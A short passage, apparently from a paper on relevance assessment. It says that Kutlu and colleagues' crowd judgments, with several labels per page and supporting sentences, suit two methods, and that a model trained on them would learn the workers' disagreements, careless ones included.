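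Kutlu and colleagues' crowd judgments come close to the relevance data both methods need, because they include several labels per page and the sentences workers chose to support their labels. A model trained on these judgments would learn to predict how the workers disagreed, including disagreements caused by careless work.
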